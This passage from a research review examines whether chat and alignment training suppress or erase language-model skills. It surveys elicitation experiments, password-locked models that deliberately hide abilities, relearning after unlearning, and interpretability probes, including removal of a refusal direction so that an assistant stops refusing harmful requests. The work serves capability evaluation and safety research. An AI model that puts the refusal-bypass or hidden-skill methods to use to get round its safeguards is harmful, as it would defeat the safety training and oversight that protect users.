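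The games measure how predictable the models are by default. An assistant that understood the advice "be unpredictable" could still put 90 percent of its probability on rock. West and Potts told the models the rules and the results so far, but didn't try a range of prompts to make the assistants play better, so the losses could mean either that training suppressed the ability to play unpredictably or that it impaired it.

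In the last experiment, people judged four-line poems by the large base model and two of the assistants, with five poems per model on each of four topics. Separate judges compared pairs of poems for originality, for pleasantness and for overall preference. A poem by the base model won for originality on all four topics, for preference on one and for pleasantness on none. West and Potts suggest that these results explain the assistants' style, because companies train on preferences, and the judges' preferences tracked pleasantness better than originality.

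A contest with one winner favours a model whose quality varies widely, because the model needs only one excellent poem in five to win. The base model's poems also had the lowest typical preference rank, 10.5 out of 15. Still, the loss of variety is easy to see in the samples. Three of the five coffee poems by Meta's assistant open with the same line about a rich aroma, and the other two share an opening about a steaming cup. All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly".

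Further training can restore some of the randomness. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on random sampling makes them better at it, although some then got worse at arithmetic. To tell whether alignment training had only hidden the ability, researchers would need to test whether an assistant relearns it faster than a model that never had it.

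### Asking for several answers with probabilities

An assistant that always tells the same joke may still be able to tell many others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verbalized Sampling* by asking for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one joke. A program can then pick one of the five at random according to the stated probabilities.

They trace the lack of variety to a habit of human raters, who tend to prefer text that reads as familiar even when it is no better. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality q plus a bonus for familiarity, α · log π_base(y|x). Putting this reward into the formula from the mathematics section gives

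π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x,y)/β)

The exponent on the base model's probability is now greater than 1, so training exaggerates the differences between the base model's probabilities. For example, the base model might give five equally good jokes probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1 (invented values), the exponent is 6. After training, the first joke has a probability of 85 percent and the second 15 percent, while the other three together have less than half a percent.

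According to this formula, the trained model still ranks the jokes in the same order as the base model. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, so if a user could sample whole answers at a temperature of 6, the original percentages would return exactly. In practice, temperature applies to one token at a time, and raising it also makes nonsense more likely. This is one reason West and Potts could not fix the random numbers by raising the temperature. Another may be that real training doesn't fit the formula exactly.

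A model that always gives the most familiar response will tell the best-known joke when asked for one joke. When asked for a list of jokes with probabilities, it can still produce a varied list that gives common jokes higher numbers, because such a list is the most familiar response to that request. Assistants nearly always choose California when asked to name an American state, but Zhang and colleagues found that when assistants were asked for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities came much closer to how often the states appear in pretraining text.

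In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on Tülu 3 at different stages of training, comparing the results with the base model. After alignment training, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, much more than asking directly did.

So most of the lost variety was suppressed, at least for this task. The remaining third may be gone, or recovering it may take a better prompt. The result may also be overstated, because asking for a list of five answers encourages a model to make them different, just as the assistants avoided repeating numbers. This would raise the measured variety even though the sample would no longer match the base model's distribution. In the random-number task, the method would leave the random choice to a program. An assistant can correctly state that a fair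 choice gives all eleven numbers equal probability, but it may still answer 7 when asked to choose one.

### Chess

In November 2024, Dynomight had various language models play chess against Stockfish, a chess program, on its easier settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that most did badly, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, played well. The chat version of GPT-3.5 played poorly, and so did newer chat models.

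OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so it isn't a base model, and the comparison doesn't show that chat training wiped out the skill. It differs from the chat models in that it continues text without the markers that separate a user's turn from an assistant's. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, calls it OpenAI's last remaining completion model.

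A completion model can play chess by continuing a written record of the game. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, describes a prompt made up of a standard game-record header and the moves so far. The header names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and gives them ratings of 2900 and 2800. If the record ends in "1. e4", the model writes "e5", a common reply. For its next move, it receives the longer record and predicts again.

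The format matters because OpenAI's models probably learned chess from game records. OpenAI's researchers have written that GPT-4's pretraining data included such records, limited to games by players rated 1800 or higher, which is strong club level. Predicting the next move well in these records largely means predicting a good move. A chat model receives the moves in a user's message and has to give its own move in an assistant's reply, where the text looks quite different from a game record.

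Dynomight then tried to improve the play of GPT-4o, a chat model. Three short examples of positions with correct replies helped a good deal, as did fine-tuning on games. The most revealing change was to have the model write out all the moves so far before adding its own. Its answer then contained a game record, with the new move directly after the previous one, as in a completion model. Willison attributes much of the drop in quality to the change from completion to chat, and says that extensive work on the prompt made GPT-4o play much better.

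The prompt only had GPT-4o repeat moves that were already in the user's message. That couldn't teach it to judge a position, so much of its skill must have been there already. The extra text also gives the model more computation before it moves, which could help by itself. Having it write the same amount of unrelated text first could separate the two explanations. Three short examples are far too few to teach anyone to play chess, so their effect is further evidence of a suppressed skill. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret, because training on whole games can teach new skills as well as bring out existing ones.

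The experiment doesn't show whether the skill came back in full, because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model for comparison. Dynomight guessed that OpenAI's recent base models, which outsiders can't use, would play very well. He thought the company's training data must matter too, since open-weight models played badly whether or not they had been tuned for chat.

The chat format may make it harder to name an author in the same way, by taking the name out of its usual place in a byline. Chat models may also be more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gave Llama 2's base and chat versions several wordings of each question and found that rewording changed the chat model's answers more. A test with one fixed prompt is therefore more likely to underrate the chat model, even if the prompt is carefully worded.

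### Reasoning over many attempts

In chess, a better prompt restored much of a skill that chat models seemed to lack. In mathematical reasoning, researchers disagree about whether a trained model may never find solutions that its base model finds occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training differs from RLHF but also tends to concentrate probability on favoured answers.

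The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

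An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 90 percent on 70 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 on average and the trained model solves 63. With 24 attempts, both solve about 70. With 100 attempts, the base model solves about 99, while the trained model stays at 70 because it has no chance on the other 30.

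To check whether the trained models had simply become too repetitive, Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's. The trained model solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model. Changing the sampling didn't undo the effects of training, as with West and Potts's random numbers.

The main objection is that a base model may get the right answer by luck. If the answer to a contest problem is a whole number below 1,000, a model that guesses plausible numbers has a fair chance of finding it in hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on several mathematics tests,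 even with many attempts. Another language model graded the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate that grading was.

Yue and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution to most of them. They also saw the same crossing in programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. So luck probably explains only part of the base models' advantage in mathematics.

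Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. On some of them, the base model failed in every attempt while the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On tasks the base model already handled well, the trained model sometimes solved fewer problems when given many attempts, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found.

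*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. It applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The more problems a copy could solve in k attempts beforehand, the better it did afterward, as one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly builds on solutions the model can already find. But whether reinforcement learning only sharpened the existing distribution or added new abilities depended on the steps that came before it, so a general claim that it does one or the other is too strong.

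The problems that only the base model solved matter most for judging whether training removed capabilities. A trained model that fails all 256 attempts at one of them may have lost the solution, or it may still assign it a probability of one in 10,000. Researchers could check by measuring the probability the trained model assigns to each step of the base model's correct solutions. If only the first step had become unlikely, the trained model should be able to finish the solution when given that step. If it still failed, training would have damaged more than its choice of first step.

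## Experiments that hide a known skill and try to recover it

When a released assistant fails at something its base model could do, outsiders rarely know whether the ability is still in the network. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a model known to have a skill, training it to stop showing that skill, and measuring what it takes to recover it. Because they know how well the model did before this training, they can tell how much of the skill an elicitation method misses.

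The amount of retraining needed to recover a skill is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the better experiments run the same retraining on a second model that never had the skill.

### A counting skill under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used models small enough to analyze internally. They made some with Tracr, a tool that converts a short computer program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. One program counted how often the letter "a" appears in a string. They also trained models of about 3 million parameters on examples of letter counting, so that these models learned the skill in the usual way.

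They then fine-tuned the models to count the letter "b". Many of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old capability and g is the small change, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). Here f(x) is the number of a's in the string x, and g adds one. When the task is to count b's, the model correctly answers 8 for a string with seven a's and eight b's, but it also answers 8 for a string with seven a's and three b's.

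Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Their accuracy at counting a's also fell quickly during fine-tuning, so a tester who looked only at their answers would have concluded that the new skill had replaced the old one.

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose deletion most improved the counting of a's. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old skill and lowered performance on b's. They chose the neurons by their effect on the old task, which could make the recovery look somewhat better than it was. But choosing 15 neurons to delete is very unlikely to create a counting procedure, so the procedure must have survived in the rest of the network.

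They also tried what they call reverse fine-tuning, training the altered models to count a's again. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count b's and then trained to count a's, took 4,500 iterations and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

The reduction from 4,500 iterations to 3,000 is small, but the comparison model could already count one letter, so it probably had less to learn than a model with no counting skill. For the models that took 3,000 iterations, the deleted neurons are more convincing evidence than the reduction in iterations.

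Fine-tuning sometimes changes the old computation. In the compiled models, Jain and colleagues could see which letters the network used. After fine-tuning on b's, most of the models still used the a's. This changed only when the learning rate was higher and the models couldn't use the old skill as a shortcut on the fine-tuning strings.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They used several methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A version of GPT-3.5 judged which stories contained a twist. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate, and for a control model whose pretraining stories had no twists.

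| How the twists were suppressed | Before retraining | After 30 iterations | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model fine-tuned with randomisation is the most informative, because before retraining it wrote no more twists than the control. After 30 iterations, 56 percent of its stories had twists, compared with 31 percent of the control's. But nearly every figure in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each percentage comes from only about 16 stories. If so, the difference is nine stories against five, which could easily be chance.

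The overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. All six models, including three more fine-tuned at a lower learning rate, were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 iterations. Their loss on stories with twists also fell much faster, to a level the comparison models never reached.

### Skills behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to hide more realistic skills than counting letters. Each model learned to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password was usually an innocuous sentence telling the model to read the problem carefully. Most training prompts that called for weak answers contained some other sentence in its place, so the model had to learn the exact password.

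Such a model is designed to suppress the skill but keep it, so adding the password to the prompt restores it. Greenblatt and colleagues used the password to measure the full skill, then tried to recover it by retraining the model without the password. They tested programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU multiple-choice questions.

On tasks that call for long answers, retraining on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple choice, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information about what is wanted and is harder to memorise. The correct letter among four options carries at most two bits of information. So if retraining an assistant on 50 multiple-choice questions about authorship brought no improvement, that would be poor evidence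 that the skill was gone. Retraining on full written answers that end in the author's name might work better.

Retraining also recovered skills that the examples didn't cover. Retraining on one branch of mathematics restored the others, and retraining on either programming or mathematics helped with the other. This held even for models that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a separate password for each subject, although on MMLU the benefit varied by subject. If naming authors works the same way, retraining on correct answers about a few authors should restore the ability to name others.

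Several attempts failed to recover the full skill. In the code-explanation task, the locked model levelled off well below its performance with the password, however many reference explanations it trained on. The reference explanations were the limit, because the model had learned its good answers from a stronger model trained with reinforcement learning, and imitating the references could not produce answers that good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the stronger model's answers as demonstrations instead, the locked model came very close to its full performance.

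Poor demonstrations caused a similar shortfall. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own best, and adding more examples did not close the gap. This is a problem when the model may be better at the tested skill than the people writing the examples. Few people can identify hundreds of writers from their prose, but authorship tests can always have correct demonstrations because experimenters can check the names against records of who wrote each text.

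Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the skills without demonstrations, using only a program that marked each answer right or wrong. In one version, they had the model answer 640 problems, retrained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden programming skill. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject, so there were almost no correct answers to reinforce. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to recover a skill that a model is known to have.

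In one check, they retrained locked models on more of the weak answers the models were already giving, and accuracy unexpectedly rose slightly on two of the four tasks. These examples contained no better answers to imitate, so the retraining had probably just disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that this kind of suppression is fragile.

A lock may be harder to undo if it is present from the start of training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with 18-million-parameter models that applied simple functions to short rows of digits. Some models learned the skill first and were then locked by fine-tuning, while others saw locked examples from the start. All of them could eventually be unlocked, but those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data. More extensive fine-tuning also made the lock harder to undo.

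### Retraining on some facts to test others

Relearning tests have a weakness when they test facts. If a model is retrained on the year the World Health Organization was founded and then gives the right year, it may have learned the year from the retraining rather than recovered it. Researchers can limit the retraining to a handful of examples, but if the model then fails, they may only have stopped too soon.

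Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solve this by splitting the facts into two sets, T and V, then retraining the model on T and testing it on V. The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out V from T alone. For example, learning when other events happened doesn't reveal whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. If retraining on T makes the model answer correctly on V, the knowledge must already have been in its weights. The split also allows much more retraining, because T can't teach the model the answers to V.

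They applied the test to unlearning methods, which developers use to make a model forget chosen facts. One method trains the model to give the facts a low probability, another disturbs its internal activations when the topic comes up, and a third trains it on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger used mainly an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four sets of facts, including the dates of twentieth-century events. From each set they took 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured success by a recovery rate:

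recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Even when one method was made strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on unrelated material to 25 percent, retraining brought back most of the dates.

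The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions had four options and a model that knows nothing gets 25 percent right. If the original model scored 80 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of about 70 percent, so the model regained about 45 of the 55 points it had above chance, or about 83 percent. A model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 31 percent.

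This matters for the one clear exception, in which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years for fictional people before unlearning them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. When they retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, its best score was 31.2 percent. If the model that had learned them scored about 95 percent, a score of 31.2 percent would count as a 33 percent recovery rate even with nothing left to recover. So these two methods may have removed the birth years.

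Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to erase, although they tested only one set of such facts. Models learn to recognise authors during pretraining, so the 88 percent figure is more relevant to author identification.

They also tested the method on deliberately hidden knowledge. They first taught a model random birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. They then froze those layers, which kept the stored facts intact, and trained the second half to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35 percent. Retraining on some of them brought the rest back to 83 percent, about the same as for the birthdays the model had never withheld. The test therefore works even when a model hides particular facts rather than a whole topic.

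A failure to recover is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would look the same had the answer been different. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original set of weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. No retraining experiment can prove this, because if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on the facts in T might not help recover those in V.

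The test also doesn't suit general skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent halves because practice on one problem helps with the next. Author identification falls between isolated facts and general skills. The link between a writer's style and name is close to an independent fact, but noticing style is a skill that retraining could improve. Researchers would therefore need to give the same retraining to a model that had never read the test authors, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.

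### Models that never had the knowledge

A model that was never trained on the relevant text is expensive to make, because it has to be pretrained from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for a specialised area of biology that developers often don't want models to know. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data, and for others they first filtered out documents that contained terms from the area. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

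The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the filtered topic, they scored at chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, but above chance on multiple-choice questions. Models are good at guessing from the form of the options, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent on the original version of the test. They dropped the items that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

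O'Brien and colleagues compared these filtered models with models that were trained on all the data and had the knowledge suppressed after pretraining. The two kinds looked similar in ordinary use but differed when trained further on text about the topic. They report that earlier suppression methods fail within several hundred steps of such training or fewer. The filtered models still resisted relearning the topic after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the suppressed models withstood.

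O'Brien and colleagues also trained the suppressed and the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology. The suppressed models quickly regained their knowledge of the biology, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles could not have taught either kind of model the missing facts, so the suppressed models must have kept them, and training on unrelated text was enough to undo the suppression.

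Retraining on unrelated text is a useful first check for a skill that seems lost. If it restores a model's ability to name authors, the model still had that ability. A failure to restore it is less informative, since a well-hidden skill might need relevant examples to recover.

Filtering removes knowledge, but a model can still have the general skills to use that knowledge if someone supplies it. The filtered models answered questions about the biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a model that had never read an essayist might still match an unsigned text to samples of that essayist's work.

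The 10,000 steps are also a lower bound, because O'Brien and colleagues tested only certain kinds of training, on models well below the best of their size. None of the work described here filtered out a set of authors in this way. A researcher could do so on a small scale by pretraining two small models, one with and one without the writing of 100 chosen authors, turning both into assistants, and comparing how quickly they learn the names.

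### Skills lost as a side effect

All the skills that came back so easily had been suppressed on purpose. If fine-tuning damages author identification, it probably does so by accident, while teaching the model something else. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are weaker evidence about accidental failures. A password-locked model has a simple rule for when to perform badly, and it has also been trained intensively on the good behaviour, which may make that behaviour unusually easy to recover. A side effect could consist of many small changes across the network, with no single rule to undo.

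Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied an unintended loss of ability. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, and its accuracy reached nearly 100 percent. When they fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people dropped to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

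To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Because the people were fictional and their attributes unrelated, the retraining couldn't teach the facts in the test. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100 percent, and to 96 percent even after all 62,500 steps of training on new people. If anything, comparing the 96 percent with the earlier 10 percent understates the recovery, because the 10 percent is accuracy on only the first token of each answer and the 96 percent is for the whole answer.

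Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task at hand. In their view, the early steps of new training mainly disrupt task alignment. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent. None of the other methods they tried that didn't reuse old data got above 22 percent.

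This is good evidence that a side effect can look like severe forgetting while leaving nearly all the facts in place. But it doesn't show that the facts can be recovered with little training. The retraining used questions about 50,000 people, half of the original set, which is far more than the one demonstration that unlocked a programming skill.

The remaining 4 percent may point to a slower kind of damage. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate the two processes. They pretrained a model on two groups of fictional people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so that nobody in A shared a hometown with anybody in B, for example. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, even though nobody from group A reappeared in the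 training data. After that, it slowly declined.

Their explanation uses a simplified network in which questions of the same form have similar inputs. They write the input for fact i, which they call its key, as

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

where μ is a component that all keys share, e_i is specific to the fact, and α sets how large the shared part is. The keys stay fixed, but training changes the weights that turn each key into an internal state. At the start of fine-tuning, nearly every new example pushes the model towards B's answers. Through μ, that push moves the states of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. Most of the facts about group A remain in good order, in that the correct town still ranks above A's other towns. But now B's towns outrank all of them, so the model answers wrongly.

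Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push interferes with them. The network rescales each state to a fixed size, so a large shared part makes the part specific to each fact smaller. Training then removes most of the push, and the old answers reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

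Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained language model. When they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed, recovered and then eroded. When they used real products and their manufacturers instead, the old facts never came back by themselves. The researchers think the shared push remained useful in this case because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer. Most of the old facts did return when they removed a single direction of change from each of the model's weight matrices, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

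So only some accidental loss is as reversible as a password lock, and the proportion in a commercial assistant is unknown. Palit and colleagues tested only factual recall in one pretrained model, and their new data taught facts rather than assistant behavior. They expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

Their distinction suggests what to look for in author identification. Example dialogues for an assistant resemble one another, and probably few of their answers name the author of an unsigned text. If training on these dialogues makes the model less likely to give such names in general, all authors should become harder to name at about the same time, and retraining on a few of them should bring back the others. If the training erodes individual memories, some authors would become much harder to name than others, probably those the model knew least well, and retraining on famous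 writers would do little to bring them back. A test could distinguish these cases by recording results for each author before and after retraining.

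## What the network still represents after fine-tuning

Retraining a model to test which capabilities it retains also changes the model. Researchers can instead leave the weights alone and examine the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. Each layer of a language model produces a vector of up to several thousand numbers for every token. If a tuned model still identifies a text's author internally but doesn't output the name, these vectors may contain the answer.

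The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the vectors. One common kind subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. The further a new vector lies along the resulting direction, the more likely the statement is to be true.

To test whether information survives fine-tuning, researchers can train a probe to find it in the base model, then try the same probe on the tuned model. If the probe works equally well on both, fine-tuning has left the information in much the same form. If it fails on the tuned model but a new probe trained on that model succeeds, the information is still there in a different form. If both probes fail on the tuned model, the information may be gone, or the probes may be too simple to find it.

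### Facts stay in place, but refusal changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the finished assistant. To locate factual knowledge, they had a model judge a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They then replaced the vector at one layer and token with the matching vector from "The city of Paris is in France" and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the model holds the fact.

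The maps for the base version of Llama and its finished assistant were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. However, Du and colleagues scaled each map to its own highest and lowest values, so an assistant in which every effect was half as strong would have produced the same map. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning didn't move the facts, but not whether it changed the strength of their effects.

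Du and colleagues also moved vectors between models. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but vectors moved the other way often failed. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. If the same is true of representations of authors, an assistant's later layers could still use what the base model computes about a writer.

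Probes for truth also transferred well. On six sets of statements from the Llama assistant, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the assistant's own probe. Adding the base model's truth direction to the assistant's activations also switched the assistant's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the assistant's own direction.

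Refusal was different. Du and colleagues looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then removed it from the assistant's activations to prevent refusals or added it to cause them. The table shows how often the Llama assistant refused, out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
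|---|---|---|
| No change to the assistant | 98% | 0% |
| The assistant itself | 1% | 100% |
| The version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the finished assistant. But it made the supervised version refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, so some of the base model's mechanism survived supervised fine-tuning. These experiments used requests for dangerous help, and a model might use a different mechanism when it declines to name a private person.

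The refusal mechanism changed while the facts stayed in place, as we would expect if fine-tuning mostly suppresses knowledge. Du and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which DPO made a model less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic text were still in the network, but the model had learned to bypass them, much like the wrapper around the counting skill in the previous section.

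The loss of calibration after fine-tuning still has no clear internal explanation. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which spread out or concentrate a model's probabilities without changing their order. They picked ten in the last layer of each model and found mostly the same neurons, with similar weights, before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But they compared weights, and the same neurons could still be more or less active in the tuned model.

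### Features that only seem new

Du and colleagues chose in advance which properties to look for. A crosscoder can find differences that nobody has thought of. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as San Francisco. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models:

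base vector ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(base) + b(base)

chat vector ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(chat) + b(chat)

Here f_j is the strength of feature j on the current text and is the same for both models. The vectors d_j(base) and d_j(chat) are what the feature contributes to each model, and the b terms are constants. If d_j(base) is close to zero in length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that standard training does not force features to belong to one model or both, so researchers have to judge this afterwards from the vectors' lengths.

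Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this judgement can be badly wrong. They trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. The crosscoder identified 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were also in the base model.

They traced the error to the penalty that limits the number of active features. This penalty grows with the lengths of each feature's vectors in the chat and base models. Suppose a feature's true vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. Suppose also that the feature's activation is 1, the reconstruction error for each model is the squared difference between the true and learned lengths, and the penalty is 0.5 times the learned length. Minimizing the sum of the error and the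 penalty makes each learned length 0.25 less than the true one, or zero if that would be negative. The chat vector shrinks to 0.75 and the base vector disappears, so a feature that was only weaker in the base model looks entirely new.

The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to learn two features for a shared concept, one for the chat model and one for the base model, because the penalty on the pair is no larger than on a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

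To detect both errors, they measured how well each supposedly new feature helped explain the base model's activations. A truly new feature should hardly help. They then trained a second crosscoder using BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalise their length. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the check.

The features that remained mostly concern how an assistant should behave. Different features respond to harmful requests, stereotypes, false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and the limits of its knowledge. About 40 percent of the features that remained are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

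Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the output. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the output with the chat model's own. The half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6 percent. Substituting the chat model's activations only at the chat markers worked about as well as adding the more specific half. Much of the difference between the models therefore arises at the markers, which fits the chess evidence that the chat format can hide a skill.

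A skill that fine-tuning had removed would be more likely to appear among the features found only in the base model, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored. Their method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. The dictionary might have no feature for a minor writer, who would rarely appear in the text used to train it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to unrelated models, such as a Llama assistant and a Qwen model. Such comparisons, like the earlier ones between different companies' models, can't isolate the effects of fine-tuning.

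### Features for known and unknown names

The closest evidence from inside a network on recognising public figures comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders trained on the base model for features that were active on only one of the two groups.

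A feature for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film title "12 Angry Men". A separate feature for unknown entities is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. Both features work for all four types of entity.

These features, found in the base model, also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model refused almost every time, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. They conclude that chat fine-tuning reused a mechanism the base model already had.

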